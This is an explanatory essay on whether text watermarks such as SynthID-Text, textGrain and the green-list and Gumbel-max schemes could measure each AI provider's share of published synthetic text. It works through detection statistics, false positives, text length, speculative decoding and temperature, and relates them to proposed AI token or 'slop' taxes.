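# Text watermarks as a way to count each AI provider's synthetic text

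## What would be counted, and what is a text watermark?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words that a language model picks. Readers cannot see the pattern, but a program with the right secret number, called the key, can test for it. Google DeepMind published one such scheme in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced a version of it for Claude models, to comply with European Union rules. Those rules require AI providers (the companies and other bodies that run language models and supply their output) to mark that output.

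The marks let someone test whether a particular provider's model helped write a single text. Because each provider has its own key, running every provider's test over a large body of text and counting the hits might also show how much of that text came from each provider. The quantity to estimate is the provider's share, which is the fraction of a defined body of text that the provider's models wrote. The body has to be defined because a provider's share of a month of reviews on one shopping site, for example, reveals little about its share of the pages that a search engine returns for a list of queries.

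### Why anyone would want the number

Some harms of machine text can be traced to a single text, such as a chatbot's libel about a named person, while others build up across many texts. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) collected early cases of the second kind, including knock-offs of existing books and fake travel guides on Amazon, and AI-generated images in search results. It also raised the possibility that later models will perform worse if they train on such material, and cited a comparison with the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains a little by degrading it for everyone.

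No single page causes the damage from crowding, and readers wouldn't notice if any one page were deleted. A rule against crowding, whether a tax, a cap or a duty to report, therefore can't be applied until someone measures how much text each source contributes.

### Generated, published and read text

Generated text is everything a provider's models produce. The provider already knows how much that is, because it bills customers by the token, the word or part of a word that a model writes as a single unit. Much of this text never reaches the public, because it answers a private question or goes into a company's software.

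Published text is text that other people can find. There can be far less of it than generated text, but a given passage can also be published more times than it was generated, since a paragraph that a model generates once may appear on a thousand pages.

Another option is to count only the text that people read, which may be far less than the amount published. RightsTech's *Taxing the Slop* cites figures from the music streaming service Deezer, where AI-generated tracks make up about 44% of uploads but less than 3% of streams. The ratio may differ for text, but on Deezer, AI's share is about fifteen times higher when measured by uploads than by streams.

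A watermark search runs over documents that somebody has collected, so it measures only published text. Estimating how much of that text people read also requires audience figures. In *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, Zhang and Zhang (2025) propose an index based on such figures, the share of all impressions (the times a platform displayed an item) that went to low-quality content. Researchers could weight watermark hits by impressions in the same way if the platform shared its display counts.

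### Volume against harm

A watermark count would measure the amount of text regardless of its value. It would count a 600-word translation of a vaccine leaflet the same as a 600-word page of search-engine spam. Anthropic explains that the watermark applies throughout a translation because Claude chooses every word. The economist David Friedman makes a similar complaint about tokens, arguing that a million of them might be spam or valuable legal analysis, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief.

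One response is to charge only for the bad material. *Misinformation as Information Pollution* (2023) argued for a Pigouvian tax on misinformation, which would make producers pay for the damage they do to others. Zhang and Zhang's 2025 tax likewise applies only to low-quality output. But then someone has to decide what is bad, and critics of such taxes consider that problem fatal. RightsTech avoids the problem by treating the quantity of output, good or bad, as what harms others.

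There is a formal version of that argument, by the same two economists. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, suppose that a volume *D* of AI content costs each consumer

Φ(*D*) = β ln(1 + η*D*)

in search effort and distraction, where β is the consumer's sensitivity to noise and η sets the scale. The tax per unit that makes producers face this cost is the slope of the curve, βη / (1 + η*D*). (Because the curve flattens, the charge on each unit falls as the volume grows, for fixed β and η.) In their simulations, total welfare rises steadily with AI content when β is 0.5. At 2.5 and above it drops sharply as AI content expands, and between those values it rises and then falls.

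In its table of parameters, the paper justifies the baseline value, β = 2.0, partly on the ground that it produces the rise and fall. The model shows that volume alone could do harm if readers are sensitive enough to noise, but it does not measure how sensitive they are.

The amount of synthetic text seems to be a poor measure of harm across the whole web, but a better one where space is scarce and readers expect a person to have written what they read. On a customer review site, each machine-written review pushes down one by a customer, however well it reads. How well quantity indicates harm therefore depends largely on which body of text is counted.

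### Proposals to charge by quantity

Many people want to tax AI companies by some measure of quantity. Korinek's *Future tax policy* lists fees on AI-generated tokens among the common ideas. In August 2026 three Democrats in the US House of Representatives introduced a bill to tax AI companies. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) reports that it would take 2% of the value of a company's tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more. Both rates would rise with unemployment. The same month, the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, suggested an international token tax. According to The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026), the institute conceded that Britain would have to ask foreign companies to accept continuous auditing.

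These schemes count generated text or the money it brings in, mostly out of concern about jobs and public revenue. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes that the cloud company running a model's computations keep its own record of tokens and check the provider's bill against it. If that check failed, the cloud company would apply a standard rate based on average usage, and as a last resort auditors would look inside the system.

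Tokens are an awkward unit even for this count. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the same sentence breaks into different numbers of tokens depending on the model and the language. According to Friedman's figures, as relayed by The AI Daily Brief, Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English. Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same task, as National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* points out. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that firms might reorganise their work to avoid metered tokens altogether.

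Proposals that respond to the volume of synthetic text are vaguer about measurement. The levy that RightsTech discusses would grow with a producer's output, but it includes no method of counting that output. It also leaves open whether OpenAI should pay for everything that other companies' applications write with its models. A watermark would not settle this, since Claude's mark, for example, identifies the model but carries no information about the customer. The "slop tax" that Pepi proposes in *The Slop Tax, a Brief Introduction* is a levy of about 1% on AI companies' market capitalization, rather than a charge on text as its name suggests. Zhang and Zhang observed in 2025 that a system of tradable permits for information pollution would fail because the upper limit is difficult to define. They do want mandatory standards for showing where content came from, but to help readers judge quality.

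None of these proposals uses watermarks. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue of local, state and federal options in the United States, includes a token tax but no charge on published synthetic text. Nobody appears to have published a plan to tax, cap or even report synthetic text by watermark count, so the case for such a plan depends on how watermarks work.

### How a mark gets into a text

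A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about the day's weather that breaks off after "cold and". A model would hardly ever write "sugary" next, but "overcast" and "grey" are both good candidates. Suppose for simplicity that each has a probability of one half. If a random number between 0 and 1 falls below one half, the model writes "grey"; otherwise it writes "overcast".

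A watermark of this kind changes only where the random number comes from. Raschka explains in *Claude text watermarking* that the key and the last few tokens produce a seed, which produces a score for each candidate token, and the draw favours candidates with good scores. The choices look as random as before to anyone without the key. A detector with the key can recompute the scores at every position and check whether the words in the text score better than expected by chance.

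One match is weak evidence, because in the example an unmarked text would match half the time. Twenty such choices would all match by chance in about one in a million unmarked texts. This is idealised, because real sentences rarely contain such clean choices and people edit what they paste.

The quantity that matters is entropy, which measures how much freedom the model has in choosing the next token. If the candidates have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

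*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

An even choice between "overcast" and "grey" has 1 bit of entropy. If one of the two words has a 99% probability, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits. In another of Anthropic's examples, "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" can only be followed by "Mathematica", so the watermark can't influence the choice of word. Computer code generally carries less of the watermark than ordinary prose because it often has to be exact.

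A meter based on watermarks would therefore count text by who chose the words. If Claude translates a person's essay, the whole translation counts as Claude's, but if Claude only corrects the commas, the essay may not register at all. The watermark also cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited.

### False alarms and misses

A detector gives each text a score and flags those that score above a threshold set by whoever runs it. The true positive rate is the share of watermarked texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked texts that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

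Even a low false positive rate can greatly inflate a count when few documents are watermarked. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one million documents, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are watermarked. With a true positive rate of 90%, the detector finds 900 of them. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags 999 of the 999,000 unmarked documents. Counting every hit would give 1,899 watermarked documents, nearly twice the real number, and fewer than half of those hits would be genuine.

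Testing for several providers makes this worse. With ten independent keys at 0.1% each, about 1% of unmarked texts would match at least one.

False alarms can also fall mostly on particular writers. In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Liang (2026) tested seven detectors that judge by style and found that they misclassified more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Watermark detectors avoid that cause of false alarms because they test for a key instead of a style. But Phan and colleagues warn that repeated content and shifts between languages or subjects can multiply false detections for watermark detectors too.

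However, a detector that is too unreliable to judge a single student's essay can still be useful for counting, because a count requires knowing only how many false alarms to expect, not which texts caused them. Phan and colleagues distinguish evidence about one item from evidence about a collection, where weak signals can add up if the texts are sufficiently independent. Liang used word frequencies to estimate the machine-written proportion of a collection, and his estimates were accurate to within 2.4% on known mixtures of human and machine-written peer reviews.

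### What a fair meter needs

A detector can be good enough for its original job and still produce biased counts, most obviously when texts differ in length. Anthropic says that detection works poorly on small samples, so a provider whose customers write product reviews would appear to produce less text than one whose customers write long articles, even if both supplied the same number of words. A fair counting method has to detect short and long texts equally well, or at least correct for the difference.

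A watermark also has to survive ordinary handling. Phan and colleagues describe how text is generated, then edited, translated or summarized, then stored and indexed for search, before it reaches a detector. Tests on fresh output therefore give an upper limit on how much watermarked text a meter would detect. According to Anthropic, light edits probably leave some of Claude's watermark in place, and a complete rewrite removes it.

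Resistance to forgery matters more when a watermark is used to count a provider's text than when it only labels text as synthetic. Once a provider can lose money or reputation because of its count, a rival has a reason to produce text that carries that provider's watermark.

The hardest requirement may be treating providers equally. Suppose two providers have each written 10,000 of the reviews on a site. One marks all its output, and its detector catches 90% of the marked reviews, giving 9,000 hits. The other marks half, and its detector catches 60% of those, giving 3,000 hits. A charge per hit would bill the first provider three times as much for the same number of reviews and reward the second for marking badly. An outside auditor could not easily find the cause. As Phan and colleagues note, auditors must rely on the provider's own interface or testimony when the key stays secret, which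 would let a provider that pays per hit control its own count.

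## How does a provider mark its text, and how is the mark read?

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) introduced Google DeepMind's scheme, SynthID-Text. The paper divides any such watermark into a seed generator, a sampling algorithm that uses the seed to pick the next token, and a scoring function for detection.

The seed is usually a hash of the key and the last few tokens. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. Recomputing the seeds doesn't require the prompt or the model, so it takes little enough compute to run over a large collection. The green-list watermark, the Gumbel-max watermark, SynthID-Text and OpenAI's textGrain all work this way, but they use the seed differently.

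### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) begins with a crude watermark. Before each token, the software hashes the previous one and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. The model may then write only green tokens. Someone who doesn't know the split will write a red token about half the time, so an unmarked text of *T* tokens has only a 1 in 2^*T* chance of containing no red tokens. This rule causes problems when only one word fits. For example, "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", but the model can't write "Obama" if it is red.

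The practical version only tilts the odds. A language model first gives every token a raw score, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. At each position the software then does the following:

1. It hashes the preceding token (or the last few) together with the key, and seeds a random number generator with the result.
2. It uses the generator to colour a fraction γ of the vocabulary green and the rest red.
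3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies softmax and draws the next token from the new probabilities.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by *e*^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If "overcast" is green, "grey" is red and each starts at 50%, the probability of "overcast" rises to 88%. But a red token that starts at 99%, against 1% for a green one, is still chosen 93% of the time, so the mark rarely changes a word that was already almost certain.

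To read the mark, the detector recolours the vocabulary at each position and counts the green tokens, *G*, among the *T* tokens it scores. In unmarked text it expects γ*T* of them, with a standard deviation of √(*T*γ(1−γ)). The score is the distance from that expectation in standard deviations:

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1−γ))

With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.12. If the detector finds 80, then *z* = (80 − 50) / 6.12 = 4.9. On the bell curve, about one unmarked text in two million would score that high by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use *z* > 4 as their threshold, which gives a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. At that threshold they detected 98.4% of marked 200-token passages from a small open model, and most of the passages they missed had low entropy.

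The bell curve is only an approximation here, and it underestimates the chance of a false alarm. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) instead uses the exact probability of getting at least that many green tokens by chance. For 80 green tokens out of 200, that probability is roughly one in 450,000, more than four times the bell-curve figure. The difference hardly matters for a single essay, but when counting over tens of millions of documents, one has to subtract the expected number of false alarms, and the bell curve would make that number too low.

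Repetition is a bigger problem. If the scheme hashes only the previous token, a given key always produces the same colours after "Barack". If "Obama" is green there, a biography that uses the full name fifty times contains fifty green tokens that result from one chance assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest hashing a longer window to make exact repeats rarer, and counting each repeated sequence only once. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) treats the width of the window as a setting of the scheme, alongside the hash, γ and δ. The drawback of a wider window is that changing one word alters the seed at every later position whose window contains it.

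Counting repeats only once fixes the problem within a document but not across a collection. A legal disclaimer that scores high under one provider's key will score high on every page that includes it. The false alarms therefore come in clusters, all counted towards the same provider.

The green list also changes how often the model uses each word on average. In the earlier example of two words at 99% and 1%, suppose half the vocabulary is green and δ is 2. Averaged over all the ways of colouring the two words, the rare word appears 2.3% of the time instead of 1%. A smaller δ distorts the odds less but leaves a weaker mark.

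### The Gumbel-max rule

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed a way round this trade-off in 2022. His rule leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces only the randomness in the draw. For each candidate token *v*, the key and the preceding window produce a number *R*ᵥ between 0 and 1. If the model gives the token a probability *p*ᵥ, the software writes the token with the largest value of

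*R*ᵥ^(1/*p*ᵥ)

Suppose that "grey" has a probability of 0.8 and "damp" 0.2, and that the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.9. Raising each number to the power of 1/probability gives "grey" a score of 0.5^1.25 = 0.42 and "damp" a score of 0.9^5 = 0.59, so the model writes "damp". An unlikely word has a larger exponent, which lowers its score, so "damp" wins only because its keyed number was high.

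*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta on a rival watermark, uses a race to explain why this handicap is exactly the right size. Each candidate runs a lane of length −ln *R*ᵥ at speed *p*ᵥ, and the first to finish becomes the next token. When the *R*ᵥ are uniform random numbers, the lane lengths follow an exponential distribution, and a candidate with speed *p*ᵥ finishes first with probability exactly *p*ᵥ. So "damp" still appears 20% of the time across all possible keys.

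The detector recomputes *R* for each token that actually appears in the text and adds up the scores

*s* = −ln(1 − *R*)

A token with *R* = 0.5 scores 0.69 and one with *R* = 0.99 scores 4.6. In unmarked text the average score is 1, and the sum over *T* tokens follows a Gamma distribution with mean *T* and standard deviation √*T*. In marked text the chosen tokens tend to have high *R*. The average score rises to 1.5 when the model has an even choice between two words and to 2.08 when it has four equally likely words, but stays at 1 when only one word is possible. A text made of 200 even two-way choices would therefore score about 300, while unmarked text of the same length would score 200, give or take 14. Real sentences mix free and forced choices, so they score somewhere in between.

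Researchers call a scheme distortion-free if the probability of each token, averaged over all possible keys, equals the model's own. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes Aaronson's rule as distortion-free. But the match holds as an average over keys, and a provider doesn't use all possible keys. With one fixed key, the rule involves no randomness, so the same prompt always produces the same answer, even for someone who asks again hoping for a different slogan.

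Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, argues that users won't notice the steering because almost any output is one draw from a huge number of about equally good ones. That seems right for a single answer, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants ten different answers. Both of the schemes below that companies have built into their products are designed to restore some of that variety.

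### SynthID-Text and its tournament

SynthID-Text keeps some ordinary randomness by first drawing several candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities. The same token can be drawn more than once. The software then uses the key and the window to give every token a row of 0s and 1s, called *g*-values, with one value for each layer of a knockout tournament. In each layer, it pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher *g*-value for that layer, breaking ties at random. A tournament with *m* layers starts with 2^*m* candidates, and the last one left becomes the next token.

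A two-layer tournament needs four candidates. Suppose the candidates drawn are "overcast", "grey", "damp" and "overcast", and the first-layer *g*-values are 0 for "overcast" and 1 for the other two. "Grey" beats the first "overcast" and "damp" beats the second. If the second-layer *g*-value is 1 for "damp" and 0 for "grey", the model writes "damp", whose *g*-values are both 1.

The simplest score is the average *g*-value across every token and layer in the text. Unmarked text should average 0.5. When two words are equally likely, the first layer raises its expected *g*-value to 0.625. The second layer raises its own to only about 0.61, because the first has left less randomness in the choice. Dathathri and colleagues found that, in general, more layers add evidence, but each deeper layer adds less.

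They also describe other scoring functions, some of which detect more marked text than the plain average. One is a Bayesian score that learns from examples how to weigh the evidence. Anyone can derive the distribution of the plain average in unmarked text, but the false positive rate of a learned score has to be measured on human writing that resembles the texts being counted.

The tournament is distortion-free when each match has exactly two competitors. If the two are different words, each is equally likely to win when averaged over keys, so neither word's overall probability changes. With three competitors, common words become less likely and rare ones more likely. Suppose that "grey", "grey" and "damp" meet. A plain lottery would choose "grey" two-thirds of the time, but it wins the match only seven times in twelve, because its two copies share one *g*-value and the second copy doesn't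 give it another chance at a high one. The winner also tends to have a higher *g*-value than in a two-way match, which makes the mark stronger. Dathathri and colleagues offer this as a distorting mode for providers that care more about detection than about quality.

Even with two competitors, the key produces the same *g*-values when a window recurs, which makes the same words more likely again. The odds for the text as a whole therefore drift from the model's, even though the odds for each single token do not. SynthID-Text prevents this with repeated context masking, in which the software remembers the windows it has used and draws the next token without a mark when one recurs. This keeps the odds for a whole answer in line with the model's but makes the mark sparser in repetitive text. Sander and colleagues note that windows repeat often in computer code, which already has few free choices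 to carry a mark.

### The test on Gemini users

The best evidence on quality comes from a live experiment with SynthID-Text in its non-distorting mode. Dathathri and colleagues randomly assigned a fraction of queries from users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. They compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates across about 20 million responses. The watermarked model did very slightly better on both, but neither difference was statistically significant.

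Most research on watermarks lacks such a large sample of real users. But thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a coarse measure, and the rates include only people who clicked. The comparison also looked at one response at a time, so it could not detect a loss of variety among answers to the same prompt. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this mode reduces variety somewhat. Anthropic, whose Claude models use a version of the scheme, reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it gives no figures.

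The result covers only one mode of one scheme, so it doesn't show that a green list with a large δ, or the tournament with three competitors, would go unnoticed. Still, it means a provider can't plausibly claim that marking everyday chatbot answers necessarily makes them worse.

### textGrain and its entropy budget

OpenAI describes its scheme in the technical report "textGrain: Entropy-calibrated watermarking for language model text" (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), two statisticians at the University of Pennsylvania, set out the rule and analysed it in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. The key fully determines each choice under the Gumbel-max rule, but textGrain uses the key for only part of each choice and fresh randomness for the rest.

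At each position, the key and the window sort the vocabulary into *B* blocks. They also fill a table of *B* rows and *m* columns with random numbers *G*(*b*, *j*). The software adds up the model's probabilities within each block to get *P*(*b*), and then spreads each block's probability across the columns. It looks for the spread π that puts as much probability as possible where the table has high numbers, which means maximising

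Σ π(*b*, *j*) *G*(*b*, *j*)

under two conditions. Each row must still add up to *P*(*b*) and each column to 1/*m*. And the columns may not reveal too much about the blocks:

*D*(π ‖ *P* × 1/*m*) ≤ β*H*

Here *H* is the entropy of the next token, and *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much knowing the column reveals about the block. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the entropy budget. Finally, the software uses the key to select a column, draws a block according to that column's shares, and draws a token from that block according to the model's own probabilities.

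An even choice between "overcast" and "grey" shows what the budget β does. Each word has its own block, and there are two columns. With β = 1, the software can give the first column entirely to "overcast" and the second entirely to "grey", so the key alone determines the word. With β = 0.5, the favoured word gets 89% of its column, and with β = 0.1 it gets 68%. With β = 0, each word has 50% in both columns, so there is no mark. Each word averages 50% over the two columns whatever the budget, so the scheme is distortion-free.

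The detector rebuilds the table, finds the cell for the observed token's block and the selected column, and converts the number in that cell to its percentile *Y*. It then adds up the scores −ln(1 − *Y*), which have the same form as the Gumbel-max scores and the same average of 1 in unmarked text. It scores only the first occurrence of each window. According to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*, the detector needs only the text and the key.

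Sander and colleagues prove that a distortion-free scheme can gain at most as much evidence per token as the entropy the key removes from the random choice of that token. A provider that wants its answers to vary must therefore accept a weaker mark. If its rivals choose differently, the same amount of text from each provider will give signals of different strength.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee tried to work out how much fainter the mark gets as the model's word choices become more predictable. Let Δ be the probability that the model picks any token other than its most likely one. In very long texts, ignoring constants, the number of tokens needed to detect textGrain grows with 1/Δ², while for the Gumbel-max rule it can grow with only 1/Δ. If Δ falls to a tenth of its value, textGrain needs about a hundred times as much text, while Gumbel-max can need only about ten times as much.

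That comparison slightly favors Gumbel-max because it assumes the best possible detector. A detector that just adds up the scores is subject to the 1/Δ² limit under either scheme. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also attribute textGrain's disadvantage to its fixed number of columns, and they construct another scheme that loses the same amount of entropy without having this disadvantage. More columns would help up to a point but would require more computing at every token. Their theorems concern texts of growing length, so we can infer little from them about detection in a 300-word review.

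### Faster serving can weaken the mark

Large providers often speed up their models with speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, accepts some and replaces the rest. The replacements must be drawn with different probabilities from the drafts, which makes them hard to mark with the same keyed numbers. Dathathri and colleagues describe two ways to combine SynthID-Text with this technique. One preserves the mark but may slow the model down. The other keeps the full speed, though the mark may be harder to detect.

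Speculative decoding can make watermarks much harder to detect. Sander and colleagues generated 200-token answers with an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and set each detector to a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Without speculative decoding, they detected 89% of the answers marked with either SynthID-Text or textGrain. With it, detection fell to 50% for SynthID-Text and 67% for textGrain. OpenAI's recipe for textGrain brought detection back to 84% but produced about 5% fewer tokens per round of drafting. Detection of Meta's new scheme fell only from 91% to 89%.

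Meta has an interest in this ranking and ran its competitors' schemes in its own set-up, so the exact order deserves some caution. OpenAI reports about 80% for 200-token passages, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*, though the conditions may differ. For measuring each provider's share, the size of the drop matters more than the order. Differences in serving software could give two providers very different detection rates, even with the same scheme and texts of the same length. A provider could also change that software overnight, and its apparent share would fall even though its models wrote as much as before.

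### One key for each provider

A mark belongs to a provider only because the provider's key produced the numbers behind it; the mark doesn't contain the provider's name. With another key, the hash returns unrelated numbers, so each token is green with probability γ, or has an average *g*-value of 0.5, just as in human writing. Sander and colleagues therefore treat text tested with the wrong key as statistically the same as unmarked text. Google and Anthropic both use the tournament, but a test with Google's key should detect no mark in a text by Claude.

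The counter must therefore run a separate test for each provider, using that provider's key, window and way of splitting text into tokens. The raw scores aren't comparable, since 80 green tokens and a Gumbel-max sum of 250 are in different units. To compare them, the counter has to convert each score into the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high.

Every extra key also adds to the chance of a false match. For *K* independent tests, each with a false positive rate α, the chance that an unmarked text matches at least one key is

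1 − (1 − α)^*K*

The usual remedy is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For ten keys, this raises Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold for *z* from 4 to about 4.5. A text with 75 green tokens out of 200, where unmarked text would average 50, has a *z* of 4.1, which is above the threshold for testing one provider but below the threshold for testing ten.

But this remedy is meant for testing whether any provider's model wrote the text. With the threshold at 4, a provider's own count includes about 30 false matches per million unmarked texts, no matter how many other keys the counter tries. To estimate shares, it seems better to leave each threshold unchanged and subtract the expected false matches from each provider's total. The exception is a provider with several keys, such as a new one for every model release. If its detector accepts a match with any of them, its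 false matches increase with the number of keys.

### Could one shared mark carry a provider code?

The schemes so far are zero-bit, meaning that the test shows only whether the mark is there. A multi-bit watermark also carries a short message. *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hid 36 bits in 200 tokens and recovered the whole message 91.7% of the time. The paper intends the message to hold details such as the user, the time or the model version, and doesn't propose a code for the provider. Eight bits would be enough for one, since they allow 256 codes and the EU's code of practice on marking AI content has roughly 190 signatories.

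The method lays the candidate tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability. The key produces a random point on the line, and the model outputs the token at that point. To send a message, the software shifts the point by an amount that depends on the next few bits, wrapping round at the end of the line. The shifted point is still equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, so each token's probability is unchanged. For each token in the text, the decoder computes which shifts could have produced it, then adds up this evidence over the whole text. The method encodes more bits where entropy is high and skips positions where the next token is nearly certain.

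In principle, all providers could adopt one scheme and one reading key, and a single pass over each text would return a code for Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. But to lay out the line, the decoder needs the probabilities that the model assigned. Guo and colleagues get these from the original model or from a similar open one of the same family, and many commercial models may have no such substitute. The decoder also returns a string of bits for any text, even one written by a human, so the system still needs a separate test for whether a mark is present.

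If a test with a separate key misses a marked text, that provider's count falls by one and no other count rises, whereas a decoder that gets one bit of a code wrong may credit the text to a competitor. Codes that differ from one another in many bits would make this error rarer, but they would take up more of the message.

Meta's new scheme merges two or more keys into a single mark, and someone who holds only one of them can still run a weaker test. Each provider could therefore combine a key common to all providers with a private one. The counter would test every text with the common key and try the private keys only on the texts that matched, so most human writing would need only one test. Sander and colleagues designed the merged keys for public checking and do not discuss this use. The common test would miss more short texts than a test with both keys, because each key alone is more weakly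 linked to the words the model chose.

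## How long must a text be for the mark to show?

The mark is easier to detect in a longer text. Under the green-list scheme, a marked text's surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to its length, *T*, while the chance variation grows only with √*T*. The detection score is the surplus divided by the chance variation, so a text four times as long scores twice as high.

Suppose that 40% of the tokens in marked text are green, against 25% in unmarked text. The expected score is then

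*z* = (0.40 − 0.25)*T* / √(*T* × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.35√*T*

For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is *z* = 2.33. The expected score reaches that at about 45 tokens, or roughly 35 words, so about half of marked texts of that length pass. For a rate of one in a million, the threshold is 4.75 and the text needs about 190 tokens. (Both figures rely on the bell curve. Exact probabilities push the second one up to about 210.)

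Between these two thresholds, each tenfold cut in the false positive rate requires about 35 more tokens. That hardly matters for a magazine article, but a product review may not be long enough.

A detector that misses half of the marked texts isn't much use for judging individual texts. By the same calculation, catching 90% of them takes about 120 tokens at the 1% rate and 320 at one in a million. Some texts are too short to pass, whatever they contain. If half the vocabulary is green, a text of *T* tokens, all of them green, scores √*T*, so it needs at least 16 tokens to reach the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use.

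### Why predictable text needs more tokens

The 40% in this example depends on how much freedom the model had in choosing tokens. If the green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary and δ = 2, the model picks a green token about 71% of the time when a great many tokens are equally likely, and 25% of the time, as in unmarked text, when only one token fits. In a text where a third of the positions are completely free and the rest are forced, an average of about 40% of tokens are green.

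If the model is writing a recipe and only a sixth of the positions are free, the surplus halves from 15 percentage points to about 7.5. Because the score grows with the square root of the length, the text must be four times as long to reach the same score. That means about 180 tokens at the 1% rate and 750 at one in a million, a length few recipes reach.

Detection also depends on the length of the marked passage, which may be much shorter than the document. If someone pastes 200 marked tokens with 30 surplus green tokens into their own 2,000-token article, the passage alone would score 4.9, but the whole article scores only about 1.5 because the added text brings more noise. Detectors can recover some of this loss by searching for marked spans. Sander and colleagues describe a method that tests overlapping windows of several lengths and raises the threshold to allow for the number of windows.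 With a shortest window of 50 tokens, a 2,000-token article requires about 160 tests. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, a window must then score about 3.8 to count as marked. A window that closely fits the pasted passage would still exceed that threshold.

### Detection rates for textGrain and SynthID-Text

OpenAI tested textGrain on answers to psychology questions from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages (about 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages, with a false positive rate of 1%. In a separate OpenAI test of editing, the detection rate for 400-token passages was 92% before any edits.

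The rise from 80% at 200 tokens to 95% at 400 is smaller than simple theory predicts. If every passage carried the same amount of evidence per token, the rate at 400 tokens would be about 98%. The gap is most likely because some passages allow so little choice of wording that the mark remains undetected even when their length is doubled.

The 1% false positive rate is also high for counting synthetic text, since it would produce 10,000 false matches in a million unmarked reviews. A rough extrapolation from OpenAI's two figures suggests that at a false positive rate of one in a million, the detector would find only 5% to 15% of the 200-token passages, depending on how much the passages vary.

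Sander and colleagues at Meta compared three open models on ELI5 questions, again with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. They set the threshold by scoring 10,000 unmarked answers with ten different keys, because formulas for the false positive rate are never quite exact in practice. The detection rates below are for ordinary decoding, without a draft model, and with each scheme at a fixed strength. The last column shows results from a refined test that gives less weight to predictable tokens.

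| Scheme and model | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 200 tokens, refined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain, Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 86% | 94% |
| textGrain, Qwen3.5-9B | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| textGrain, Qwen3.5-27B | 37% | 71% | 84% |
| SynthID-Text, Qwen3.5-9B | 54% | 92% | 98% |

The choice of model affects detection about as much as the choice of scheme. At 200 tokens, textGrain's detection rate falls from 91% with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 71% with the 27-billion one. The larger model's answers to the same question resembled one another more, which suggests that it had less freedom in choosing words. If a provider switched from the smaller model to the larger one, the detector would catch over a fifth fewer of its 200-token texts.

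The table also shows that two schemes can look equal at one length but not at another. On the 9B model, SynthID-Text and textGrain score the same at 200 tokens, but textGrain is 11 points ahead at 100 tokens.

These rates don't transfer directly to ChatGPT. Meta's engineers had to write their own version of textGrain because OpenAI hasn't published its code, and they acknowledge that OpenAI may use different settings. With two of the three models, they detected more 200-token answers than OpenAI did, even though they allowed only a tenth as many false positives. Perhaps OpenAI chose a smaller entropy budget, or its models' word choices are more predictable. Anthropic gives no rates for Claude.

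### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that makes a model's choices more or less predictable. The software divides the logits by it before converting them into probabilities, so a value below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, for example, probabilities of 90% and 10% for two words become roughly 96% and 4%, and the entropy of the choice falls by almost half.

All the rates in the table are for a temperature of 1. At 0.7, Sander and colleagues detected textGrain in only 22% of 100-token answers and 55% of 200-token ones, lower rates than for any of the three models at 1. Software developers who build on a provider's model can often choose the temperature. A provider's apparent share could therefore depend on settings that its customers picked for unrelated reasons, such as making a customer service bot more consistent.

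### Would a better detector help?

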